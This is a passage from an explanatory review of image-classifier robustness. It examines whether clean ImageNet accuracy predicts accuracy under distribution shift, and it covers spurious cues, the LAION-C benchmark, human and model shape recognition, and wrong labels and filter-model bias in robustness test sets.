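A weaker shift would not cause this reversal. If the background still indicated the right class in 85% of the new pictures, the background classifier would beat the shape classifier on both sets. Choosing by clean accuracy gives the wrong classifier only if the background becomes less reliable than the shape, which here means it indicates the right class in fewer than 80% of the new pictures. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024) gives a more general condition, that a misleading cue has to reverse or become weak enough under the shift.

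*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar case with colour instead of background. Colour matched the correct class in 98% of the training examples and 2% of the test examples. An ordinary model's accuracy fell from nearly 99% in training to 14% on the test, while a model restricted to shape stayed near 85% on both.

*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports an experiment on detecting buses and trucks. When the researchers strengthened the link between colour and class from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2% on the biased data, but the detection score fell by 21% on an unbiased test set. In both studies the researchers created the misleading link themselves, so the results don't show how common such links are in ordinary data.

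### Inverse correlations in existing datasets

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for such reversals in datasets that robustness researchers already used. Their main example is Camelyon17. They started with ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random starting points. They retrained only the last layer of each, with ten random seeds and for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

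Within nearly every copy, the classifiers with higher clean accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital. The differences in clean accuracy were small, so the researchers also used a method that produces more varied classifiers. It trains 24 last layers at once and adds a penalty when they are sensitive to the same features. Among these classifiers, accuracy at the new hospital rose with clean accuracy up to a point and then fell.

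The choice of models can hide this pattern. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten copies together, the points formed a vertical band with no visible slope. An earlier large study had reported a similar band. Teney and colleagues also criticise studies that discard every model without near-maximal clean accuracy, because this leaves only a "thin vertical slice" of the plot. Such studies can't find a model with somewhat lower clean accuracy but greater robustness.

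Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Two types of bird on land or water backgrounds | Clear trade-off |
| WildTime-arXiv | Subject of a research abstract from another period | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments online | Trade-off mainly when the whole network was fine-tuned |
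| WildTime-Yearbook | Portraits from another period | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off at the highest accuracies |
| WildTime-MIMIC | Hospital readmission | Mostly positive |

Only two of these five datasets, Waterbirds and Camelyon17, contain images and show a trade-off, and Waterbirds is an artificial set whose creators reversed the backgrounds. The evidence from unedited images therefore comes mainly from Camelyon17, with weak support from Yearbook. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how common inverse correlations are.

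A trade-off between clean and shifted accuracy in one group of models does not have to hold for every model. Methods that use more knowledge of the Camelyon17 task beat both the highest clean accuracy and the highest shifted accuracy in these experiments. But a developer who stops training when clean accuracy peaks can miss a more robust version of the same model.

Wrong labels may also contribute. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative. Label errors alone evidently aren't enough, since ImageNet has many of them and its models still follow the ImageNetV2 line almost perfectly.

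### What a shifted test set can miss

In many robustness tests, models with higher clean accuracy also score higher on the shifted data, which is surprising if misleading cues are a real danger. One possible explanation is that models rarely rely on such cues. Another is that the cues still predict the correct labels in most of the test sets.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second answer in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on misleading cues, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading test sets they examined still show the line, so by their criterion these sets are poor tests of whether a model relies on misleading cues. For better tests, they suggest, among other things, using data changed by outside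 events such as a pandemic.

A company that will use its classifier on ordinary new photographs needs to know how accurate it is on them, even if the shift is mild and the ranking of models stays the same. "Misspecified" is too harsh for a test that measures this. Selecting only test sets where shifted accuracy doesn't rise with clean accuracy would also exaggerate how often clean accuracy misleads. But the argument does show that a rising trend on a mild test is no evidence that a model will cope when a cue's correlation with the label reverses.

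A test set can also contain the harmful shift but hide it in an average. Suppose 15% of the new cow and camel pictures have swapped backgrounds, where the background classifier is right 10% of the time, and the other 85% are like the training pictures. Its overall accuracy is

0.85 × 95 + 0.15 × 10 = 82.25%

The shape classifier still scores 80%, so the background classifier wins on average while failing on nine tenths of the swapped pictures.

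In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden groups of this kind using OODSelect, a method that searches for shifted examples on which accuracy on the line does not hold. In widely used benchmarks, they found subsets where higher clean accuracy predicted lower shifted accuracy, some of which made up more than half of the shifted test set.

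A search through many subsets can find a reversal by chance, so any subset it finds needs to be checked on models that weren't used in the search. Teney and colleagues describe their subsets as semantically coherent, meaning the examples share recognisable content, which makes chance a less likely explanation. They also cite an earlier example, a subset of CIFAR-10 called CIFAR-10-Neg, which has a negative correlation.

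The overall ranking is still correct despite such subsets, and a user whose pictures resemble the whole test set should choose the model with the higher average. That model is the wrong choice for a user whose pictures mostly resemble the reversed subset.

### Ranking, prediction and safety

The argument for relying on clean accuracy often combines three claims that need different evidence: that clean accuracy ranks models correctly under a distribution shift, that it predicts how accurate they will be under the shift, and that it shows they are safe to use.

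There is good evidence that clean accuracy predicts how models rank under shift when they were trained on the same data and the shift is mild. That evidence comes from ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, the later satellite images in FMoW and many corruptions. Clean accuracy is a much less reliable guide to ranking when models have different training data. Zero-shot CLIP, for example, is less accurate than Noisy Student on clean ImageNet but has higher average accuracy under shift. Even when the training data are the same, the model with higher clean accuracy can be less accurate on new hospitals in Camelyon17 or under shifts that reverse a background cue.

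Predicting accuracy requires more than a correct ranking. ResNets lose far more accuracy on ImageNet-R than on ImageNetV2, and their clean scores don't show how large either loss will be. As Baek, Jiang and colleagues note in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), the line relating clean to shifted accuracy helps researchers choose a model, but they need labelled pictures from the shifted data to estimate the model's accuracy on that data. Miller and colleagues conjecture that once the line is fitted on such pictures, it predicts the accuracy of ordinary models trained on the original data to within one point for shifts such as ImageNetV2 and FMoW. But fitting the line requires testing models on the shifted data, so researchers can't rely on clean accuracy alone.

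None of these correlations shows that a model is safe. The best model in a ranking can still be too inaccurate for its purpose, and average accuracy doesn't show which pictures the model gets wrong or how much harm those errors do. A tumour detector with 95% clean accuracy that performs at chance at another hospital is useless there, even if every other detector does worse. Olawale Salaudeen, who worked on both of the 2025 papers above, warns in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* against assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

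### Models with nearly equal clean accuracy

Even where the line holds, it is most informative about models whose clean accuracies are far apart. A scatter of a point or two around the line hardly affects the ranking when clean accuracies range from 50% to 90%, but it can be larger than all the differences between the models when they range from 90% to 91%.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that clean accuracies are spread evenly over a range of r points, that each point of clean accuracy brings one point of shifted accuracy, and that the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of e points. The variance of evenly spread scores is r²/12, so the line explains

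R² = (r²/12) / (r²/12 + e²)

With r = 40, an R² of 0.996, the value for ImageNetV2, corresponds to a scatter of about 0.7 points. An R² of 0.95, about the value Taori and colleagues found for ObjectNet, corresponds to about 2.6 points. Keeping the scatter the same and narrowing the range gives:

| Range of clean accuracy | R² with 0.7 points of scatter | R² with 2.6 points of scatter |
|---|---|---|
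| 50% to 90% | 0.996 | 0.95 |
| 85% to 91% | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 90% to 91% | 0.13 | 0.01 |

These are illustrations, and the true scatter among today's best models may be larger or smaller. But a correlation measured over the whole history of ImageNet doesn't justify ranking the current leaders' robustness by differences of tenths of a point in clean accuracy.

Models with equal clean accuracy can also differ in robustness for reasons other than chance. DeepAugment and AugMix barely changed a ResNet-50's clean accuracy but greatly raised its accuracy on corrupted pictures. The small trade-off on Yearbook appeared only among the most accurate models, which Teney and colleagues note is the range where leading models compete.

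Choosing a model by validation score can still work when the scores fall in a narrow range. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested methods for removing misleading cues on the Follicles dataset. Models with similar validation scores differed noticeably on the test set, but the one with the best validation score still did best. Those validation scores used the true labels of the misleading cue. With automatically generated labels, choosing by validation score was about as good as choosing at random.

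### Other ways to predict shifted accuracy

Researchers have looked for better predictors than clean accuracy that still avoid the work of labelling new pictures. *STAMP*, from September 2026, needs only pictures from the original dataset. For ImageNet models, it compares the class probabilities that a model gives for 2,000 pairs of pictures from the same class and 2,000 pairs from different classes. If SV is the average squared distance between the two sets of probabilities in same-class pairs, and AV the average in different-class pairs, then

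STAMP = 1 − SV / AV

A high score means the model's outputs differ little between two pictures of a teapot, for example, but a lot between a teapot and a terrier. Before computing the score, the researchers use a separate set of validation pictures to adjust each model's confidence. The procedure takes about 12 seconds per model.

Across 27 ImageNet models, the score's rank correlation with accuracy under distribution shift was 0.98 on ObjectNet, 0.94 on Dollar Street, 0.93 on ImageNet-A, and 0.91 on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. Some of that correlation remained on all five datasets after the researchers corrected for clean accuracy, so the score appears to contain information beyond clean accuracy.

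Its advantage over clean accuracy is less certain. On Dollar Street, clean accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.90, and 27 models are too few to be sure of a difference of 0.04. In a second experiment, with 44 chest X-ray models, ordinary performance on the original hospital's data predicted the ranking elsewhere slightly better on average, with a correlation of 0.73 against 0.72.

STAMP also gives each model a single score, so it predicts the same ranking for every shift. It would choose the wrong cow and camel classifier too. If both classifiers always put all their probability on one answer, the background classifier gives different answers to 9.5% of same-class pairs and 90.5% of different-class pairs, while the shape classifier does so for 32% and 68%. Their scores are

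background: 1 − 0.095 / 0.905 = 0.90

shape: 1 − 0.32 / 0.68 = 0.53

The background classifier scores higher because its answers are more consistent on the original pictures, which contain no sign that the cue will reverse.

Other methods use unlabelled pictures from the new setting. *ODP-Bench*, by Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), compares ten of them on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The table shows rank correlations between predicted and actual performance for three of the better methods:

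- ATC sets a confidence threshold on labelled original pictures and takes the share of new pictures above it as the predicted accuracy.
- Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model keeps the same answer when software alters a picture.
- Agreement measures how often different models give the same answer.

| Shifted test set | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
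| ImageNet-C | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 |

The three methods do badly on Camelyon17 and Waterbirds, where a better guide than clean accuracy is most needed. They do well on ImageNetV2, but clean accuracy is already an excellent guide there. A new background isn't a problem by itself, since all three methods had correlations above 0.9 on NICO++, where the backgrounds change.

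Yu and colleagues suspect that the failures come from confident mistakes. In CelebA, a set of portraits, most blond people in the training pictures are women, and models confidently classify blond men as not blond. A method that relies on confidence then predicts high accuracy on pictures the model gets wrong. Relying on agreement between models doesn't help either if they all learned the same cue.

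Labelled pictures from the new setting avoid this problem, and a first check does not need many. With 400 randomly chosen pictures, an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of about four points, which is too wide to separate two leading ImageNet models. But 30 pictures would be enough to reject the background classifier, which would get about three right, while the shape classifier would get 24.

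## Do robustness test sets have the same faults?

Few developers have labelled pictures from every setting in which people might use their model, so most rely on public robustness test sets, which have their own problems. Web-scale training data may include the kinds of images that a set's creators expected to be unfamiliar to models. Some sets contain many wrong labels, as ImageNet does. Others consist of pictures that certain models got wrong, which makes them unusually hard for those models.

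### Test images that are no longer unfamiliar

Large web collections contain the same kinds of blur, noise and compression damage as ImageNet-C. A model trained on one of these collections could score high on ImageNet-C because it can recognize objects despite unfamiliar damage, or because its training data included similar images, such as thousands of blurry photos of dogs, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

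The same question applies to drawings. Li and colleagues cite two studies, led by Prasanna Mayilvahanan, in which researchers retrained CLIP on subsets of a LAION web dataset. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), they removed the training images most similar to the robustness test images. CLIP lost accuracy on some test sets, but its overall performance stayed high. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), they removed whole styles, so that a model could train on photographs without seeing any drawings or other renditions. CLIP then lost a significant part of its performance on renditions.

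CLIP therefore needed drawings in its training data to do so well on drawings, though it had not just memorised near-copies of the test pictures. This matters for the claim that a model can handle kinds of images it has never seen, but not for someone who only wants to sort cartoons, because CLIP is good at cartoons either way.

### LAION-C

To test that claim, Li and colleagues designed six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. Their test set, LAION-C, applies each one at five strengths.

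| Distortion | What the software does | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of a grid with another picture of similar colour | 28 × 28 tiles |
| Glitched | Moves blocks of the picture sideways and pulls the colours apart | 20 blocks |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, bent line segments | 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 1,000 shapes |
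| Stickers | Pastes on small patches from other pictures | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | Changes of up to the full brightness range |

The researchers applied these to 4,368 ImageNet validation images, producing about 131,000 test pictures. They merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, snake and boat, and removed pictures that showed objects from more than one broad class. This avoids many of ImageNet's label problems. For example, a sidewinder labeled "horned viper" still counts as a snake.

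To check that the distortions are unfamiliar, the researchers compared both test sets with LAION's web images. They used a CLIP network to turn each picture into a list of features, then calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between collections. If two collections have average features μ₁ and μ₂, and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ that record how the features vary together, then

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

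where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Collections with the same averages and covariances have a distance of 0. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C, so LAION-C is less like the web images by this measure. Some of both distances must come from the subjects of the pictures, though, and a distance between whole collections can't show that a particular distortion never occurs on the web.

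Models also score lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, but that could be because its distortions destroy the pictures. Li and colleagues ruled this out for most of the set by fine-tuning a large vision transformer on over 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the same distortions. The model's accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics, from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 70% to 97% on glitched pictures. For stickers and geometric shapes, the paper gives conflicting figures for the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, so the size of those gains is unclear.

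The same experiment shows how quickly LAION-C would lose its value if developers trained on its distortions, which the researchers ask them not to do.

For now, LAION-C separates models that have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. Of the 58 models tested, two medium-sized vision transformers have clean accuracies of 85.4% and 85.5% but score 36.4% and 47.1% on LAION-C. Among 40 models that do reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C disagree for about one pair of models in six (a Kendall correlation of 0.66).

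That ranking may not matter in practice, because no camera produces mosaics made of other photographs. Li and colleagues offer LAION-C as a stand-in for unexpected input in general, which works only if models that handle its distortions also handle other unexpected inputs. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to corruptions was only weakly related to robustness on ImageNetV2, which is discouraging. LAION-C is a good test of whether a model can handle something new, but a developer who expects a specific problem, such as rain on the lens, should test for that problem.

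### People and models on LAION-C

Li and colleagues also tested 19 students in a darkened room. Each student saw a picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each completed 600 trials, for a total of 11,400. The table compares their accuracy with that of the models EVA, its successor EVA-02 and GPT-4o.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA | EVA-02 | GPT-4o |
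|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 42.8% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 65.1% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 45.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 93.6% | 80.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 54.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 66.8% | 54.1% |

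The researchers conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers, whereas a few years earlier people were far ahead. The averages support this, but the models' lead comes entirely from the last three distortions, on which EVA-02 averages 70.2% and the best people 46.5%. On mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, EVA-02 averages 63.3% and the best people 64.0%. People also beat every model on the strongest vertical lines.

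The models may have had an advantage on stickers and shapes. EVA and EVA-02 learned partly by filling in hidden parts of pictures, so they had some training on partly covered images. The strongest stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then rely on the visible background. Because there are only 16 classes, a background feature such as water can rule out many of them.

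Comparing the best person with the best model is also uneven. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the best person in each row is the best of about six people, while the models were the strongest of dozens. The average person is a fairer guide to human ability under these conditions, and EVA-02 beats that average on all six, though people might have done better with longer viewing times.

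People and models also make different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, κ. Let p₀ be the share of pictures on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and pₑ the share expected by chance from their accuracies. Then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

If a model and a person are each right on 60% of pictures, they would agree on 52% by chance (pₑ = 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.18 / 0.48, or about 0.38. A value of 1 would mean they fail on exactly the same pictures. The highest values on LAION-C were around 0.45, so a model with human-level accuracy can still fail on pictures that people find easy.

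### Shape without detail

People are clearly better than AI at recognising an object from its outline alone. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested this in a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur with no outline. A third type filled the picture with many small objects, which kept the detail but destroyed the overall shape.

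The researchers compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. On silhouettes, the networks consistently did worse than people, and none reproduced the human pattern across all versions.

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, a 2026 study, gives an idea of how large such a gap can be. The researchers rendered objects with the shape of one category and the surface texture of another. When the pictures had no shading to suggest depth, people named the shape correctly in 87% of trials, while five leading networks did so in 35%. The researchers told people whether to name the shape or the texture but gave the networks no such instruction, so the tests were not the same. But the networks gave either the shape or the texture in only about 61% of trials, so half of the 52-point gap remains even if either answer counts as correct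 for them.

These results are compatible with those from LAION-C. A picture covered with stickers still contains scraps of fur, colour and background, which a model can combine better than a person can in 2.5 seconds, while a silhouette contains none of these. Within LAION-C, too, people do best relative to models on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, which disrupt texture and fine detail. Whether models "match people" therefore depends on which cues remain in the test pictures.

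Researchers disagree about whether the weakness with shapes is permanent. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026), who works for the company BrainChip, argues that convolutional networks are biased towards texture by design and that more data won't fix this, but also calls the research on the question "split and unresolved". The argument doesn't cover transformers such as EVA-02. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) finds that models differ in how they process whole shapes, and proposes that robust systems should use both shape and texture.

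### Wrong labels in sets derived from ImageNet

ImageNet-C uses ImageNet's validation pictures, so about 12% of its labels are wrong as well. Sets with new pictures need their own check, which Volkov and colleagues found a way to do without relabelling. They ran GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2 model, which tend to make different mistakes, and kept only the pictures for which both chose the same class. Two such models are usually right when they agree, so a label that contradicts them is suspect.

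Sometimes both models are wrong, of course. To estimate how often, the researchers repeated the procedure on ImageNet pictures from the same classes, with the ReImageNet labels as the correct answers. They attribute any additional contradictions in the robustness test set to its labels:

wrong labels ≥ (contradictions in the test set − contradictions in ImageNet) × pictures on which the models agree

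The models agreed on 3,541 pictures in ImageNet-A. Their shared answer contradicted the label on 14.80% of these, compared with 2.57% for ImageNet. The difference of 12.23 percentage points corresponds to 433 pictures, or 5.8% of ImageNet-A.

| Test set | Contradictions in ImageNet | Contradictions in the test set | Ratio | Estimated minimum of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 2.6% | 14.8% | 5.8 | 5.8% |
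| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.7% | 13.4% | 2.8 | 5.6% |
| ImageNetV2 | 4.7% | 11.2% | 2.4 | 4.4% |
| CounterAnimal (animal photographs) | 2.0% | 4.8% | 2.4 | 2.2% |
| ObjectNet | 5.3% | 9.0% | 1.7 | 2.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 3.0% | 5.0% | 1.7 | 1.5% |

Volkov and colleagues summarise this as error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as ImageNet's. These ratios compare how often the two models contradict the labels, so they can't be multiplied by ImageNet's 12% rate of wrong labels to estimate how many labels are wrong in the other test sets. Doing so would wrongly imply that two thirds of ImageNet-A's pictures are mislabelled.

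The estimated minimum is also uncertain. It depends on the two models being as reliable on the robustness test set as on ImageNet, but ImageNet-A consists of pictures that mislead classifiers, and one misleading background can fool both models. ReImageNet also lists every noticeable class in a picture, while a test set like ImageNetV2 accepts only one. If both models name a second object that is in the picture, the method counts the label as wrong when it is only incomplete. However, the method misses every wrong label that both models also predict.

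### How a failure screen collects wrong labels

ImageNet-A's high ratio points to a more general problem with failure screens, which keep only the pictures that chosen models get wrong. These screens are meant to find hard pictures, but they also keep mislabeled pictures that the models classified correctly.

Guo measured this effect by applying 482 different screens to image sets with known label errors, mostly ImageNet's validation images. A short formula describes what happens. Let π be the share of wrong labels before the screen, c the share of wrongly labelled pictures that survive it, and f the share of all pictures that survive. Out of N pictures, πN have a wrong label and πcN of those survive, while the survivors number fN in total. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is therefore

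θ = πc / f

The share of wrong labels rises whenever c is larger than f, which means that wrongly labelled pictures survive more often than pictures in general. Guo's figures make it possible to work out c, along with the survival rate of correctly labelled pictures:

| Screen | All pictures that survive (f) | Wrong labels among survivors (θ) | Wrongly labelled pictures that survive (c) | Correctly labelled pictures that survive |
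|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% | 100% | 100% |
| One ResNet-50 fails | about 25% | 28% | 63% | 20% |
| All 66 supervised classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% | 21% | 1.7% |

Increasing the number of models from one to 66 cuts the correctly labelled pictures to about a twelfth, but the wrongly labelled ones only to a third. The strictest screen still removes most of the wrongly labelled pictures, because at least one classifier gives each of them the same wrong label as ImageNet.

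Guo found that each time a stricter screen halves the number of surviving pictures, the share of wrong labels among them grows by a factor of about 1.34 if the screen adds more models, and 1.49 if it shows one model more views of each picture. Guo fitted a curve for this growth to classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, and it then predicted the results for zero-shot models and for models with large-scale pretraining with an average error of 2.4 points.

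A strict screen finds wrong labels about as well as a method designed to find them. When Guo ranked the pictures by the classifiers' average confidence in the label and took the same number from the bottom, 58% had wrong labels, compared with 61% of those from the screen.

### Better models make the problem worse

Writing d for the share of correctly labelled pictures that survive, the formula becomes

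θ = πc / ( πc + (1 − π)d )

As models improve, they fail on fewer correctly labelled pictures, so d falls. If d falls towards zero while any wrong labels remain, however few, θ approaches 100%.

CIFAR-10 comes close to this. Only 0.8% of its 10,000 test labels, or about 80, differ from the most common human answer. Guo's best classifier for the set also gets about 80 pictures wrong. A typical classifier fails on 47% of the wrongly labelled pictures. If the best classifier fails at the same rate, about 38 of its 80 apparent mistakes would be wrong labels. Several strong classifiers all failed on between 13 and 36 pictures, and about half of those had wrong labels.

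Guo's curve underestimates such cases, and it does so on ImageNetV2 too. It predicts that 46% of the 726 pictures that all 66 classifiers miss have a wrong label, but a separate human relabelling found that 67% do. Anyone who builds a hard test set from new pictures should therefore check a sample of the pictures they keep and not rely on the curve.

### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard

Guo next examined two test sets that researchers had built by selecting pictures that models failed on. ImageNet-Hard, from 2023, has 10,980 pictures. Its creators kept pictures that a CLIP model couldn't classify correctly in any of 324 crops at different positions and zoom levels, then removed 2,280 with debatable labels. About half of the pictures come from ImageNet, so Guo could look them up in ReImageNet, which had a settled annotation for 5,464. For 32% of those, none of the answers that ImageNet-Hard accepts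 is correct. The creators had inspected pictures themselves and estimated 14.7% for the whole set.

The other half comes from sketches, ObjectNet and smaller sources. One person labelled 200 of these pictures without seeing any model's answer, and could decide on 143. The existing label was wrong on 41% of those 143. The rate was highest for ObjectNet, at 66%, but the photographer knew what the object was, so a "wrong" label there may only mean that nobody can recognise the object in the picture.

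ImageNet-A did much better. The same person was able to judge 140 of its pictures and found that 10% had a wrong label (margin of error 5% to 16%). That is no higher than the 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole, although ImageNet's rate for the same 200 classes is only 6.5%. Guo concludes that wrong labels are not measurably more common in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet. But the person marked another 60 pictures as unclear, so the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

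The way ImageNet-A was screened explains part of the difference. When Guo ran a similar screen on ImageNet's validation images, 24% of the pictures that survived had wrong labels, far below the 60% that the curve predicts for such a strict screen. ImageNet-A's filter models could choose among only 200 classes. With fewer wrong answers available, they made fewer mistakes, so fewer pictures survived, but the share with wrong labels stayed about the same. When Guo allowed all 1,000 classes, three times as many pictures survived and 28% of them had wrong labels, close to what the curve predicts for that looser screen.

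Even so, 24% is well above 10%, and the rest of the difference probably comes from the graduate students who picked clear, correctly labelled pictures by hand after the screen. Guo's results for AdVQA, a benchmark of questions about pictures, fit this explanation. Its builders kept questions that fooled models but removed those that people judged invalid. Annotators disagreed about the official answer to 10.5% of its questions, compared with 19.2% in an ordinary set.

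Current multimodal language models can't yet replace such checks. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge the labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. The models found 68% of the wrong labels on ImageNet pictures that had passed a screen, but only one of the 14 that the person had identified in ImageNet-A.

### What corrected labels change

Wrong labels lower scores on ImageNet-Hard, but the size of the correction depends on whether the old labels still count as correct. If they do, and ReImageNet's classes are added to them, the best of Guo's 103 models rises from 62.5% to 70.5% on the ImageNet half, though it still gets credit for repeating a wrong label. If only the classes that ReImageNet's annotators found in the picture count, the same model rises from 64.3% to 65.3% on the pictures that show any ImageNet class. It gains credit for 26% of its former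 errors and loses credit for 13% of its former successes, but it had far more successes than errors, so the gains and losses nearly cancel.

With the stricter scoring, the top ten models move by at most two places in the ranking. A developer who used ImageNet-Hard to choose between two models with clearly different scores would probably have chosen correctly, but its low scores were a misleading measure of how much models still had to learn.

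Relabelling the selected images solves much of this problem. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 supervised classifiers get wrong. Another 36 models scored 22% on them, and about half of their errors were on images with wrong labels. 444 of the images show only the labelled class, according to both the 2020 relabelling and ReImageNet. The 36 models scored 44% on those, so these images are still hard. But only about 8% of the images remained, so building a large test set this way requires a very large starting pool.

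Careful labels also allow robustness tests within ImageNet. ReImageNet's annotators marked 410 single-class pictures as renditions, such as toys and drawings. EfficientNetV2 scores 9.8 points lower on these than on single-class pictures in general, DINOv3 7.3 and EVA-02 4.2, while the three multimodal language models lose 1.3 to 2.3. Volkov and colleagues suggest that learning from language helps models recognise stylised objects. The language models may also have seen many more cartoons during training, and the same uncertainty applies to ImageNet-R. With 410 pictures, the margin of error is about four points, so the smallest losses could be due to chance.

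### Tests that are hardest for the models that filtered them

A test set built from the pictures a model gets wrong can be unfair even if every label is right. Suppose models A and B each classify 80% of pictures correctly, and both are wrong on the same 12%. If the test set consists of the 20% that A gets wrong, A scores 0% on it. B is wrong on 12 of every 20 of these pictures, so it scores 40%. If B had been the filter, the scores would be reversed, so the 40-point gap comes entirely from the choice of filter.

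ResNet-50 was the filter for ImageNet-A. It scores near zero because the images were selected for its mistakes, so part of any other model's lead over it also comes from the selection. Other networks trained on ImageNet did almost as badly, so they shared nearly all of these mistakes. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 47.9%. Some of that must come from better recognition, but CLIP also learned from different data, so it was less likely to share ResNet-50's mistakes.

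ImageNet-Hard reverses the roles by using CLIP as the filter. Zero-shot models usually have high effective robustness on natural shifts, but Guo found that 22 of them averaged −3.7 points on ImageNet-Hard, meaning that they did worse than their clean accuracy would predict. After the labels were corrected, the average was +2.1 points, though many of the corrections outside the ImageNet half came from the two language models.

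On the ImageNet half, where people made the corrections, the average rose from −12.5 to −8.4 points, so wrong labels explain about a third of the shortfall there. Selection against CLIP could explain some of the rest, since similar models tend to make similar mistakes. So could the use of ImageNet's own pictures, which favour models trained on ImageNet.

LAION-C has a milder form of the same problem. Li and colleagues chose its distortions after finding that models coped well with simpler ones, and set the highest strength so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would do no better than chance. Low scores on LAION-C are therefore not typical of how models handle unfamiliar distortions.

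Using filter models from several families would spread the disadvantage more evenly, but each added model makes the screen stricter and raises the share of wrong labels, so people need to check the pictures that remain. Builders can instead choose pictures by a rule that doesn't depend on any model's predictions, as ObjectNet's creators did with an app that assigned rooms, angles and rotations at random.

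## Should robustness tests replace clean accuracy or stand beside it?

The best image classifiers are now hard to separate by clean accuracy, but the robustness test sets that could replace it have wrong labels and biases of their own. Some researchers want to focus more on robustness, some want to repair ImageNet, and some doubt that any general-purpose test is a good guide.

### The argument for moving effort to robustness

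The argument has four premises:

1. Research effort is limited, and much of it follows leaderboards.
2. Further gains in clean accuracy carry little information.
3. Models in use meet pictures that differ from their training data.
4. A measurable robustness target would attract work that makes models more reliable in use.

The history of AI supports the first premise. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes how chess led AI researchers of the 1960s to concentrate on methods for searching through possible moves and neglect other problems and approaches. Sponsors have also deliberately used benchmarks to steer research. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology invested more than $6.5 million in a face recognition challenge between 1993 and 1998 because the Department of Defense wanted more research on the technology.

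The second premise holds at the top of the ImageNet leaderboard, where the gaps in accuracy between models are tiny compared with the share of wrong labels, but not for smaller models, which clean accuracy still separates well.

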